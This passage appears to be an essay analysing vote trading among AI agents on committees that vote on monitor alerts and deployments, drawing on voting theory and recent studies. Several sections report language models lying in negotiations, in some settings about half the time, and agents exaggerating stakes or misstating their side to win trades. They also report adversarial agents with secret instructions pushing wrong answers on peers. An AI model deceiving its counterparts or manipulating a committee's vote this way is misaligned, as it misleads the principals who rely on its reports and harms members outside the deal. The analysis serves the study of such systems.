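He concludes from the last two cases that trading helps only when the stakes are low enough for most voters to be largely indifferent. The test makes this more precise. The two distributions have the same average gap, so the traders gain equally in both, but trading does more harm in the second because the outsiders care more. Low stakes aren't enough, because if every member cared half as much about everything, the Gini would stay the same and a harmful trade would still do half as much harm. For trading to help, a few members have to care a great deal while the rest hardly care.

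Agents on a committee that votes on a monitor's alerts might care little about most alerts and a lot about a few. Suppose an agent's intensity on an alert is about 0.05 nine times out of ten and about 1 the rest of the time, and the agent is equally likely to favor either side. The average intensity is then 0.145 and the average gap between two randomly drawn intensities is 0.171, which gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.59. In a committee of 11, the average swap raises the group's total by about 0.013.

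Even here, we should expect about two-thirds of swaps to harm the group. In these swaps, each trader cares nearly equally about the two alerts, so the traders gain almost nothing while the outsiders lose. The remaining swaps involve at least one agent who cares strongly about only one of the two alerts, and they help the group enough to make the average effect positive.

Small changes in the assumptions can erase the gain. If an agent's usual intensity is 0.1 instead of 0.05, the Gini falls to 0.43 and the average swap leaves the group worse off by about 0.014. At a usual intensity of 0.05, the average swap helps only if strong views arise in roughly 6% to 44% of cases. Below that range, too few swaps involve a strong view, and above it, too many outsiders hold one.

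Correlation between an agent's intensities on the two proposals can also change whether the average swap helps. An agent that feels strongly about everything has small gaps, which makes trading worse. A specialist that cares about only one of the two proposals has the largest gap possible for its total intensity. If every agent is such a specialist, with half caring about each proposal, the average gap is twice the average intensity and the average swap helps. This does not establish whether real AI agents have independent or specialised values.

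### When opponents care more than supporters

Jones also constructs a population in which trading works very well. Half of the members oppose each proposal and half support it, but most opponents care intensely and most supporters only slightly. The average intensity is 5/6 among opponents and 1/6 among supporters. About 95% of trades help the group, and the average trade adds 1.023 to the total.

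Simple majority rule does badly in this population because six mild supporters can pass a proposal that five members strongly oppose. Most traders want an extra vote to block a proposal, so a swap that changes a result usually blocks one that should have failed. The outsiders also gain as a group, because on average the five mild supporters among them lose much less than the four strong opponents gain.

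But a committee could fix this more directly by raising the number of votes a proposal needs. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) describes the best voting rule for a single decision when members' values are private, independent and from the same distribution. That rule requires a certain number of yes votes and ignores intensity. It gives the highest expected group welfare of any rule under which members have no reason to lie about their values.

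The reason is that a member who supports a proposal will report whichever intensity makes it most likely to pass. To keep reports honest, a rule must therefore give a mild supporter the same expected influence as a passionate one. Once it does, the rule gains nothing by asking how much anyone cares. The right number of votes depends only on how much supporters and opponents care on average:

votes needed = the smallest whole number above n × (opponents' average) / (supporters' average + opponents' average)

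If both sides care equally on average, simple majority is the best rule for deciding each proposal on its own, and the committee in Jones's symmetric examples already uses it. Trading votes could improve on that rule only by using how much members care about one proposal compared with another, and a swap reveals only which proposal each trader cares about more.

In the lopsided population, the formula gives 11 × 5/6, or about 9.2, so a proposal should need 10 of the 11 votes to pass. Compared with simple majority rule without trading, this would raise the group's expected total by about 4.6 over the two proposals, more than four times what Jones's average trade adds. This comparison combines results from the two papers and appears in neither. If an AI committee gains a lot from vote trading, its principal should first check whether the committee has the wrong voting threshold.

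### American voters' preferences

To get closer to real preferences, Jones used the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. Respondents rated their positions from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support) on ten issues, including gun background checks, greenhouse gas rules, free trade and a universal basic income. Jones smoothed the answers into a probability distribution for each of the 45 pairs of issues. He then calculated which trades members of a hypothetical committee would make.

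About a third of trades helped the group, and the average trade had a value of −0.08. An earlier draft covered only one pair of issues, government action on inequality and the overall level of regulation, and Jones found that 38.5% of those trades helped. Many of the cut-offs were close to the naive strategy, even though opinion on many issues was lopsided and almost all the pairs were highly correlated. The naive strategy may therefore be a good approximation outside the symmetric cases where it is exactly right.

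Nobody in the survey traded anything, so this is evidence only about human preferences. The scale has three steps on each side of neutral, so it can't record that one respondent cares twenty times as much as another, and such cases may be the most important. If differences that large exist, the survey understates the inequality that makes trading worthwhile. The calculation also treats two people who both answer 7 as caring equally, though they may not.

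### When everyone can trade

Jones also extends the analysis from one trading pair to the whole committee by pairing members at random, with one left over. Each trader must then allow for the other pairs' trades when it estimates the chance that its own swap will matter. An exact solution is difficult because the votes are no longer independent, so Jones approximates by treating them as independent.

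Most of his results barely change, and with a symmetric distribution the naive strategy is still an equilibrium. Traders can't adjust much to other people's swaps unless they can predict which way those swaps will go. They can predict this in the lopsided population, because most traders there are trying to block something. Each extra blocking vote is then less likely to change the outcome, so the average benefit of a trade falls.

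The approximation assumes that a five-to-four split in the votes of the other nine members reflects a five-to-four split in their preferences, which may be false once some of them hold two votes and others none. For a large committee with symmetric values and independent intensities, a different approximation avoids this problem by treating the vote total and the group's total value as normally distributed. If members pair up at random and every pair with opposite priorities swaps votes, a committee with uniform values loses about 5% of the advantage that voting has over tossing a coin. The Gini coefficient needed to break even falls from 0.5 to about 0.45, so trading by everyone is a little easier to justify than a single trade, but it still harms the group in all three of the symmetric examples in the table.

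Logrolling can also do harm when members know each other's payoffs and can make more complicated deals. In a computer simulation, Charroin and Vanberg drew each member's payoffs at random from a uniform distribution and showed them to everyone. Members took turns proposing the deal that would benefit them most, and each deal could cover up to six projects. With three members and three projects, logrolling lowered the average payoff under majority rule by about 8%. The loss was 24% with three members and 18 projects, and about 50% with five members and 18 projects. Losses grew with the number of projects because members had more deals to make.

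These percentages aren't directly comparable with Jones's figures, because the deals are different. But an AI committee that handles hundreds of alerts and deployments has far more possible deals than either model includes.

### A fee for trading

The trades that help the group most also help the traders most, because both benefits depend on large gaps. Jones therefore suggests charging a fee to trade. With uniform values, a fee of 2/3 per trader would deter everyone except those whose gap is above 2/3, and every remaining trade would help the group.

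The 2/3 is measured in units of the gap. In a committee of 11, a trader expects to gain only 126/512 of its gap, which is at most 0.246, so a fee of 2/3 payable before the vote would stop all trading. The equivalent fee before the vote is 2/3 × 126/512, or about 0.16.

Even after that correction, the fee is higher than it needs to be. Jones's figure of 2/3 assumes the partner has an average gap of 1/3. But the partner pays the fee as well, so any partner still willing to trade has a large gap too. The table shows how different fees affect pairs with opposite priorities. It extends Jones's calculation and assumes the committee gets the fees back, so they cost the group nothing.

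| Smallest gap worth trading | Fee in advance, 11 members | Share of pairs that still swap | Average effect per swap | Average effect per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fee) | 0 | 100% | −0.082 | −0.082 |
| 1/4 | 0.062 | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| 2/5 | 0.098 | 13% | +0.049 | +0.0064 |
| 1/2 | 0.123 | 6% | +0.082 | +0.0051 |
| 2/3 | 0.164 | 1% | +0.137 | +0.0017 |

A fee that rules out gaps below 1/2 is enough to make every remaining swap helpful in expectation, because the two gaps then add up to more than 2m. A slightly lower fee, with a cut-off of 2/5, gives the largest total benefit. Jones's fee produces about a quarter of that benefit because it blocks nearly all swaps, including many good ones.

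At best, trading with a fee gains 0.0064 per pair, much less than the 0.082 lost by trading without one. A principal who isn't sure of the right fee would lose little by banning trades altogether, at least if intensities are uniform.

Setting the fee requires knowing the distribution, and a single fee works only if the distribution is symmetric. Otherwise, Jones notes, different kinds of swap would need different fees, and the committee might have to pay some members to trade. It would be simpler to instruct agents to trade only when their gap is large, but the gap is hidden, so nobody could check whether they complied. A fee gives them a reason to comply, if they value what they pay.

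### Where the model may not fit

Jones's traders are short-sighted and swap one vote for one vote. A member with a single overriding concern can't trade its votes on five minor proposals for one crucial vote, and three members can't arrange a deal together. Jones lists both kinds of deal as questions for later work. More flexible deals would let members express stronger preferences, but they could also harm outsiders more, as in the simulation by Charroin and Vanberg.

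The traders also know the exact distribution of everyone's values, although the naive strategy requires them to know only that it is symmetric. A principal who wants to know whether trading will help may need more detail, since the answer can depend on a difference as small as whether an agent's usual intensity is 0.05 or 0.1.

Jones also assumes that no member is known to have more at stake than another, which is false in many committees. Azrieli and colleagues show that with at least three members, known differences in stakes can make intensities worth asking for even on a single decision. In their example, two members usually value a reform at either +10 or −100, and a third usually values it at +1 or −1. The best rule that treats all members alike and ignores intensity is unanimity, which gives an expected total value of about 2.6. A rule that uses reported intensities and gives nobody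 a reason to lie raises this to close to 5.

That rule is sensitive to the exact distributions. If members don't have to be treated alike, a weighted majority rule is an easier solution, and it is always best for a single decision. A principal who knows that one agent usually has more at stake can give that agent more votes from the start, so it doesn't have to trade for them.

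## Do AI agents have preference intensities to trade on?

An AI agent has something to trade if its designer gives it a role with stakes, or if it votes on behalf of a person who has stakes. In both cases, most of the theory of logrolling applies. Preferences that a language model picks up in training are a weaker basis for trading, because they shift with the wording of a question and tend to be similar across models. An agent that is merely confident in its answer has no stake in the result.

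### Roles and scores

A designer could write the numbers from the committee of A, B and C into the agents' instructions, so that A scores +9 if the alert goes to a human and −2 if the deployment goes ahead. The designer could also describe the stakes less exactly in words, for example by telling A that it is the security reviewer and should worry most about missed alerts. If the agents act on these stakes, Jones's model applies without changes. The designer can also choose specialist roles, which produce the large gaps between intensities that make the average swap helpful.

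Adding up the scores only makes sense if a point is worth the same to the principal whichever agent earns it. If the designer doubled all of A's scores, trades that favour A would look better for the group, though nothing outside the committee would have changed. A designer who can set a common scale already knows the intensities that the agents hide from one another, so weighting their votes would be simpler than letting them trade.

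Language models roughly follow the priorities they are assigned. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 profiles that varied how much weight to give their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflict. Abels and colleagues used each model's moves to infer what it seemed to value, allowing for short-sighted or erratic play. The broad priorities matched the instructions, but the exact weights varied with the model, the game and the priority. That may be good enough for a trader, who needs to know only which of two proposals matters more, but it is less useful to a principal who wants to know whether the trades help, since that depends on how much each proposal matters.

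Models follow short lists of priorities more closely than long ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had models rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then put each model's ranking into its instructions before it judged moral dilemmas. The reminder often made the model's choices match its ranking less closely. They cite earlier work in which similar instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values and only 4% with six. Giving an agent a role with one or two clear concerns is therefore the safer design.

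### The interests of a person

Suppose the residents of an apartment building each send an AI agent to vote on repairs and house rules. The residents are the ones who gain or lose from the votes. They want different things, and the other agents can't see how strongly each resident cares. Group welfare then means the same thing as it does for human voters, so the theory mostly still applies, including the finding that trading votes without knowing how strongly others care usually leaves the group worse off.

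An agent may not represent its principal's stakes accurately. A resident has a fair idea whether she minds more about the noise or the heating, but her agent has to estimate this from what she has said. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on this kind of estimate, using examples with flights, apartments and hotels. A typical question in systems that rely on such estimates is how much a person would pay for an item. The researchers then looked for a single utility function, a rule that gives each option one number, that would reproduce a model's answers. Even the best-fitting function left large and persistent inconsistencies.

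Errors like these make trading more harmful. Take Jones's committee of 11, with every intensity equally likely, and suppose each agent mistakes which of two proposals matters more to its principal a quarter of the time. The average gap that a trader actually gains falls from 1/3 to 1/6, because the wrong swaps cancel a third of the gains from the right ones. The outsiders lose as much as before. The expected loss to the group therefore doubles, from 0.082 to 0.164 per swap. (This extends Jones's formula and assumes that mistakes are equally likely at every gap. Real mistakes would probably cluster where the two intensities are close, which would do less damage.)

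An agent that knows little about its principal may do much worse. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, prompted five leading models of the time to answer 180 opinion questions as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers differed from people's answers 6.14 times as much as different countries' answers differed from one another. Optimising the prompts cut this ratio to 1.94. So a Brazilian's answers were a better guide to a Japanese person's views than the answers of a model told to respond as a Japanese person. An agent with years of its principal's messages has more information than just a nationality, and newer models may use such information better.

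### Preferences learned in training

An agent with no role and no client might still prefer some outcomes to others. The best-known evidence that language models do comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from getting a pet parrot to AIs gaining property rights, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer A or B, and each pair appeared in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility to every outcome with this formula:

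chance of choosing x over y = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which converts the result into a probability. The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

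It is less clear that these utilities measure intensity. For any one pair, the formula infers a large difference in utility from a reliable choice, but people can reliably choose ten dollars over nine without caring much. A second test comes closer to measuring intensity. If a model's utilities reflect the strength of its preferences as well as their order, a 50–50 gamble between two outcomes should have a utility halfway between theirs. Larger models came closer to that midpoint.

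Khan and colleagues think some of these preferences come from how the question is asked rather than from the model. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked the same model to compare 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking reappeared. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and they consider forced choices more revealing. Neither experiment can show whether the model is indifferent or has been trained not to state a preference.

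Which result matters for a committee depends partly on its voting rule. He and Yu's evaluators may abstain, and an agent that would rather abstain has an intensity near zero, so it gives up almost nothing by trading its vote away. Such weak preferences could be common. Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing two abstract values, and between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. For one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, counting only the remaining, firm answers raised the correlation between its stated ranking and its forced choices in dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7. For many models, the correlation disappeared if they could also be neutral in the dilemmas. A few firm preferences among many weak ones is the unequal pattern that passes the Gini test, though ranking privacy against truthfulness is quite different from voting on a deployment.

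Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one when comparing them with the same unrelated outcome. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences passed.

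The same models ordered two versions of one outcome correctly 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly. They made errors when they had to weigh a version against something unrelated, which is the comparison a vote trader has to make. An agent may correctly rank a serious alert above a minor one and still be inconsistent about whether either matters more than a deployment.

The test was strict, since one small dip in seven steps counted as a failure. Even so, a curve that never falls fitted most of the results closely. Letting a model reason before answering helped in five of the six cases where Ajayi and colleagues tested the same model with and without reasoning.

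| Model | Sequences with no reversal, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Model size helped less reliably, since the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model beat the largest in both columns. Subject matter made a bigger difference. With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species and 39% on outcomes about personal freedom. A principal can't infer much from either figure about alerts and deployments, which would need their own test.

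Wording also matters, but more for some models than others. In a test in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often moved a model's opinions by more than the typical difference between countries. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), 30 models chose between short-term and long-term benefits in eight settings. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points from one setting to another and others barely moved, so it makes sense to test the particular model that will sit on the committee.

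Even a stable ranking of outcomes may not affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them what a sponsor would fund if their entry won. Other models judged the entries without seeing the prize. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Entries written with an added plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

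Voting is more like choosing than like writing an essay, so a model's votes could still follow its utilities. But logrolling takes some initiative, and an agent with preferences of this kind might accept a good swap a colleague proposed but never look for one itself.

If learned preferences did drive an agent's trades, its principal would have little reason to welcome it. A trade that gives a model the deployments it prefers helps no one else unless those deployments are good. Whether it helps the model is a question about AI welfare, and Zhou and Ackerman suggest that their result counts against treating these rankings as desires.

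### Confidence in an answer

Some systems weight each agent's vote by how sure it is. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes one, ReConcile, in which every agent gives an answer and a confidence score, and the answer with the highest combined confidence wins the round. These scores don't measure preference intensity. If an alert is real, escalating it is equally good for an agent that is 95% sure of it and one that is 60% sure, because they want the same thing.

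Two such agents could still swap votes, each giving up its say on the question it is less sure about. Jones's formula doesn't apply to the swap, because neither agent has a gain or loss to put into it. Whether the swap would make the committee more accurate depends partly on whether its members make the same mistakes. Kaesberg found in experiments with Llama 3 agents that giving them extra information at the voting stage, such as confidence scores, made little difference to the group's performance.

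### Whether agents' preferences are independent

Jones assumes that members draw their values independently, so knowing one member's values doesn't help predict another's. Language models violate this assumption even before they communicate. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause.

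One example is *Preventive Maintenance Scheduling Approach*, a vote on Monolith, an MIT Media Lab site where AI models vote on set questions. The models had to choose one of six maintenance plans for a fictional factory. GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, from rival companies, each answered eight times, and all 16 answers were for the same plan, which monitors the critical machines and services the rest on a calendar schedule. A third model timed out, and no human voted.

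This example proves little. The plan may have been the best one, and eight answers from one model are closer to one opinion than to eight. Monolith's *Decision Round Dashboard* also lists 15 other decided rounds. Still, neither model had anything to offer the other on that question.

Agents that can see each other's votes become more alike still. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options at random. One agent at a time then saw everyone's current choice and chose again. Nobody told the agents to agree, and there was no right answer. For nearly all of the ten models tested, one formula described how they chose:

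chance of choosing option 1 = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

Here m is the share of agents on option 1 minus the share on option 2, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent chooses either option with equal probability. At β = 3.75, the value in a theoretical curve that matched GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the larger side about 82% of the time.

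A group reaches full agreement quickly only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Because this threshold rises with group size while β tends to fall, most models can agree quickly only up to a certain group size. De Marzo and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026) put that limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they examined. ScienceAlert covered the study in *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

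These agents had no stakes, so the experiment mostly shows how an indifferent agent votes. They voted with the majority and got nothing in return, where a shrewd trader would exchange its vote for support on something it cared about. However, nobody had offered them a trade.

Agents can also drop views they do hold. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a follow-up by the same group with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy. Groups of 50 often settled on a position that their members leaned against individually, because a chance majority had formed early. According to City St George's, the London university, agents running on a Llama model individually preferred one option in a pair, but groups of six or more settled on the other. He and Yu's panel of evaluators, with seven members,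 falls within that size range. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, conclude that group size is a key driver of what such agents choose.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, April 2026) tested how a single agent responds to pressure from its peers. The agent answered questions after reading the opinions of five others, some of which had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two of these adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. When all five were adversaries, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Longer arguments and more capable adversaries lowered accuracy more, and a reasoning model was similarly susceptible.

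Some of that collapse may be sensible. An agent that believes its colleagues are honestly looking for the right answer should take note when three out of five disagree with it. With private values, A no longer has this reason to reconsider, because it can't learn from C's vote on the alert what the alert is worth to A. The models were mostly from 2024 and none had a stake of its own to defend, so the experiment doesn't show whether a security reviewer would abandon its role as easily. Dolan also notes that competing goals or specialised roles could change how agents behave in groups.

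If agents on a committee follow one another, votes will be more lopsided and fewer members will be pivotal, so fewer votes will be worth trading. In Jones's symmetric committee of 11, the nine members outside a swap split five to four about 49% of the time. If each of the nine instead had an 80% chance of being on the same popular side, they would split that way about 8% of the time. Swaps would then change results far less often, whether for better or worse.

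### Agents that have something to trade

Suppose B were a copy of A, gaining 9 from the alert (E) and losing 2 from the deployment (D). E would pass by two votes to one and D would fail by three to none. Swapping votes wouldn't change either result, because each copy would vote as the other would have. The copies also wouldn't agree to a swap, because both would want to give up a vote on D and neither would give up a vote on E. This is true whether or not they can see each other's intensities.

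Agents with completely opposed preferences have no reason to trade votes either. If B lost 9 from E and gained 2 from D, neither agent would give up its vote on E. A designer can create room for a trade by making one agent responsible for catching threats and another for shipping software on time, so that they disagree but have different priorities.

Both agents could run on the same model and still logroll, because their stakes come from their roles. Two models from rival companies with the same instructions may have no more to trade than A and its copy.

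## Can AI agents find worthwhile trades when preferences are hidden?

Agents that can't see how much the others care about an issue can ask them, but the others may exaggerate, because a trader gets better terms if its partner believes it is giving up something valuable. Recent bargaining experiments suggest that the strongest models find most of the value in a two-party deal even when they know only how their partner ranks the goods. However, these models might not find trades that are good for a committee.

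### Why asking doesn't settle the matter

In the committee of A, B and C, A votes to approve the deployment (D), which lowers its payoff by 2, in exchange for B's vote to escalate the alert (E). If they can only trade one vote for one vote, A gains nothing by exaggerating this loss, because B compares only its own gain and loss. But agents that can talk can negotiate the terms.

Suppose the committee also has a third proposal, F, worth +3 to A, −3 to B and −1 to C. It too would fail by two votes to one. A claims that D would hurt it more than E would help it, so it can't agree unless B votes for F as well. In version 1, where each trader's favourite is worth 9, B accepts because it still gains 4, down from 7. A's gain rises from 7 to 10, and C loses 1 more than before. In version 2, where the favourites are worth only 3, the same demand would leave B 2 worse off than no deal, so B refuses.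 A and B each miss out on a gain of 1, but C avoids a loss of 6, so the committee as a whole is 4 better off than if A and B had traded votes on only D and E.

B has the same reason to exaggerate, so two agents can talk themselves out of a deal that both want.

An agent can also lie about which side it is on, and this works even when the terms of the trade are fixed. If B supported E, it could pretend to oppose E and trade A a vote that it would have cast for E anyway. A would then vote for D and get nothing in return.

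### A limit on any bargaining procedure

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no negotiating procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem covers one seller, one buyer and one item. Each side knows what the item is worth to itself, but knows only the probabilities of the other side's possible values. The two values are independent and their ranges overlap, so a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Under these conditions, no procedure can do all of the following:

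- complete a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller, and only then
- make honesty each side's best policy when the other side is honest
- ensure that neither side expects to lose by taking part
- manage without money from an outsider.

Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The best procedure that meets the last three conditions completes a sale only if the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. It captures about 84% of the possible gains and misses the deals with the least to gain.

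*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) cites the theorem but tests language models on cases where it doesn't apply. For a kilogram of rice, the sellers' lowest acceptable prices run from $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyers' highest from $2.10 to $3.00. These ranges overlap only at $2.10, so a fixed price of $2.10 would suit every pair. The models reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time, but this is not evidence that they can do better than the theorem allows.

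The theorem also doesn't apply directly to logrolling, because vote traders have no money to even out a deal, which should make bargaining harder. But the theorem counts only the buyer's and seller's gains, and the deals that fail because of private information tend to be the ones with small gains. In Jones's model, swaps with small gains for the traders are also the most likely to harm the committee. Some failed bargaining might therefore protect the other members, much as his fee does.

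### How often agents lie

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models negotiate against one another in cases from a business-school course, such as a job offer and a licensing deal. Each side had private information. The lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11% for Grok 4.

Lying was often more common when the two sides were bargaining over a single price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate was 23.3% in the cases with several issues and 50.4% in the case with one, and o4-mini-high's rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that bargaining over a single price encourages lying because the arguments for a price, about costs, urgency or rival offers, are hard to check. A claim to care deeply about a deployment is at least as hard to check, so the lower rates may not be the better guide to vote swaps, even though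 a swap involves at least two issues.

Agents that lied more than their opponents took a larger share of the gains. The effect looks small, at 3.23 percentage points for each one-unit gap in lie rates. If one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, a gap of 20 percentage points in lie rates would correspond to less than one percentage point of the gains.

Misleading claims helped the agents even less in *Used Car Salesbots?*. In one set of tests, the seller knew both sides' price limits and the buyer knew only its own. Another model rated the seller's honesty about its limit from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). The five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for statements that are misleading but technically true. Yet the uninformed buyer got more than half of the gains with every model. With Claude Opus 4.7, it got 69%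 and the seller got 28%. When the buyer knew both limits instead, the seller did better. The uninformed side often opened with an offer beyond what the other could accept, while the informed side made a milder first offer and conceded more.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, which made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained buyer and seller together, their total gain was smaller than that of the untrained models. Training agents to win votes for their principals could have the same result, though the experiment did not involve vote trading.

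Agents may not be honest even when the rules make honesty their best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions with each of two models under a rule that gives bidders no reason to misstate what an item is worth to them. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so only 3.3% of the time, although its bids were close and the item always went to the right bidder. Such small errors may matter more on a committee, where slight errors about preference intensity can change whether the average trade helps.

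### Working out what the other side wants

An agent may not need its partner to be honest about its priorities if it can infer them from the conversation. *GENEGO* describes an agent that does this by recording every offer, repeatedly judging which of two items the partner seems to want more, and combining those judgements into a ranking. The agent identified the partner's top priority on 97% of turns and the full order on 82%. It was right 94% of the time when its confidence was high and 14% when it was low. It averaged 22.0 points per negotiation, compared with 19.1 for an agent that relied on a well-written prompt.

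For a one-for-one vote swap, A needs to know little more about B's intensities than their ranking. If A can tell that B cares more about the deployment than the alert, it knows what to offer. But GENEGO's scores don't measure how its partners fared, let alone a third party like C. And its partners wanted more or less of the same items, whereas a vote trader must also work out which side its partner is on.

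Knowing the other side's priorities doesn't guarantee a good deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. They had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each had its own private weights for the terms. The buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked summary of what the other wanted, with 100 negotiations in each condition. Each agent's score ran from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal.

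When only the seller had the summary, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but the seller didn't benefit from having the summary. When both had summaries, their combined score rose slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148.

The reasoning of informed agents shows that, by the middle of a negotiation, they had usually identified most of the other side's main priorities. Sellers then moved towards what the buyer wanted without asking for much in return. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

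Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making each agent state, before every offer, one thing it would give up and one thing it wanted in exchange, which is very close to the form of a logrolling offer. The requirement didn't bring deals any closer to the best available ones, and among informed agents the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, though with 100 negotiations in each group that rise could be chance. Agents made sensible individual offers that didn't fit together over several turns.

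This weakness should matter less for a single swap, because the rule already requires each agent to give the other a vote. It should matter more when agents bargain over many proposals at once, because one could keep giving away votes to please its partner. The experiment used an older model than today's best, and the next results show how much the choice of model matters.

### How much of the value they capture

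*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with language models in a three-player trading game. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player's values for the other colours were private and ranged from 10 cents to $1. In each of nine turns, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another.

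Qian and colleagues also wrote Bayesian agents for the game. These agents assign a probability to each set of values the other players might have, and rule out any set inconsistent with an offer someone has accepted or refused. They then propose the trade with the highest expected payoff. In the two-colour version, they achieved 74% of the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off, and they did better than people and language models in every version. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

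The two language models made generous offers, sometimes as many as five chips for one, and other players rarely refused them. The Bayesian agents asked for more and were refused more often. A committee of generous traders would complete many swaps, including many that hardly benefit the agents proposing them. However, both models date from 2024, and green chips work like money, which vote traders don't have.

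A more recent experiment removes the money and varies what the agents know. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, paired copies of ten current models in a barter game and told each agent to maximise its own gain. Each agent has plenty of one of two goods but prefers the good its partner has plenty of. Some agents have a strong preference, valuing the two goods at 95 and 5 per unit, and others have a mild one, such as 55 and 45. In one condition an agent knows its partner's ranking of the goods, and in another it knows the exact values. The table shows what share of the largest possible joint gain four of the models achieved.

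| Model | Knows partner's ranking | Knows partner's exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The left-hand column is the closest thing to hidden intensities, and two of the models lost almost nothing by not knowing them. Exact values made those two do worse because they showed how far an agent could push its partner. Suppose A has a mild preference, B a strong one, and each holds three units of what the other wants. Swapping three for three gives A a gain of 30 and B a gain of 270. If A can see B's values, it can tell that B would still accept one unit for three. A's gain is then 120 and B's is 80, so A has quadrupled its own gain while the total has fallen from 300 to 200. (These figures apply the experiment's values to one possible trade.)

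A's demand for a vote on F was the same kind of move. A rule that allows only one-for-one vote trades prevents it, so that restriction may be worth keeping if agents know a lot about each other.

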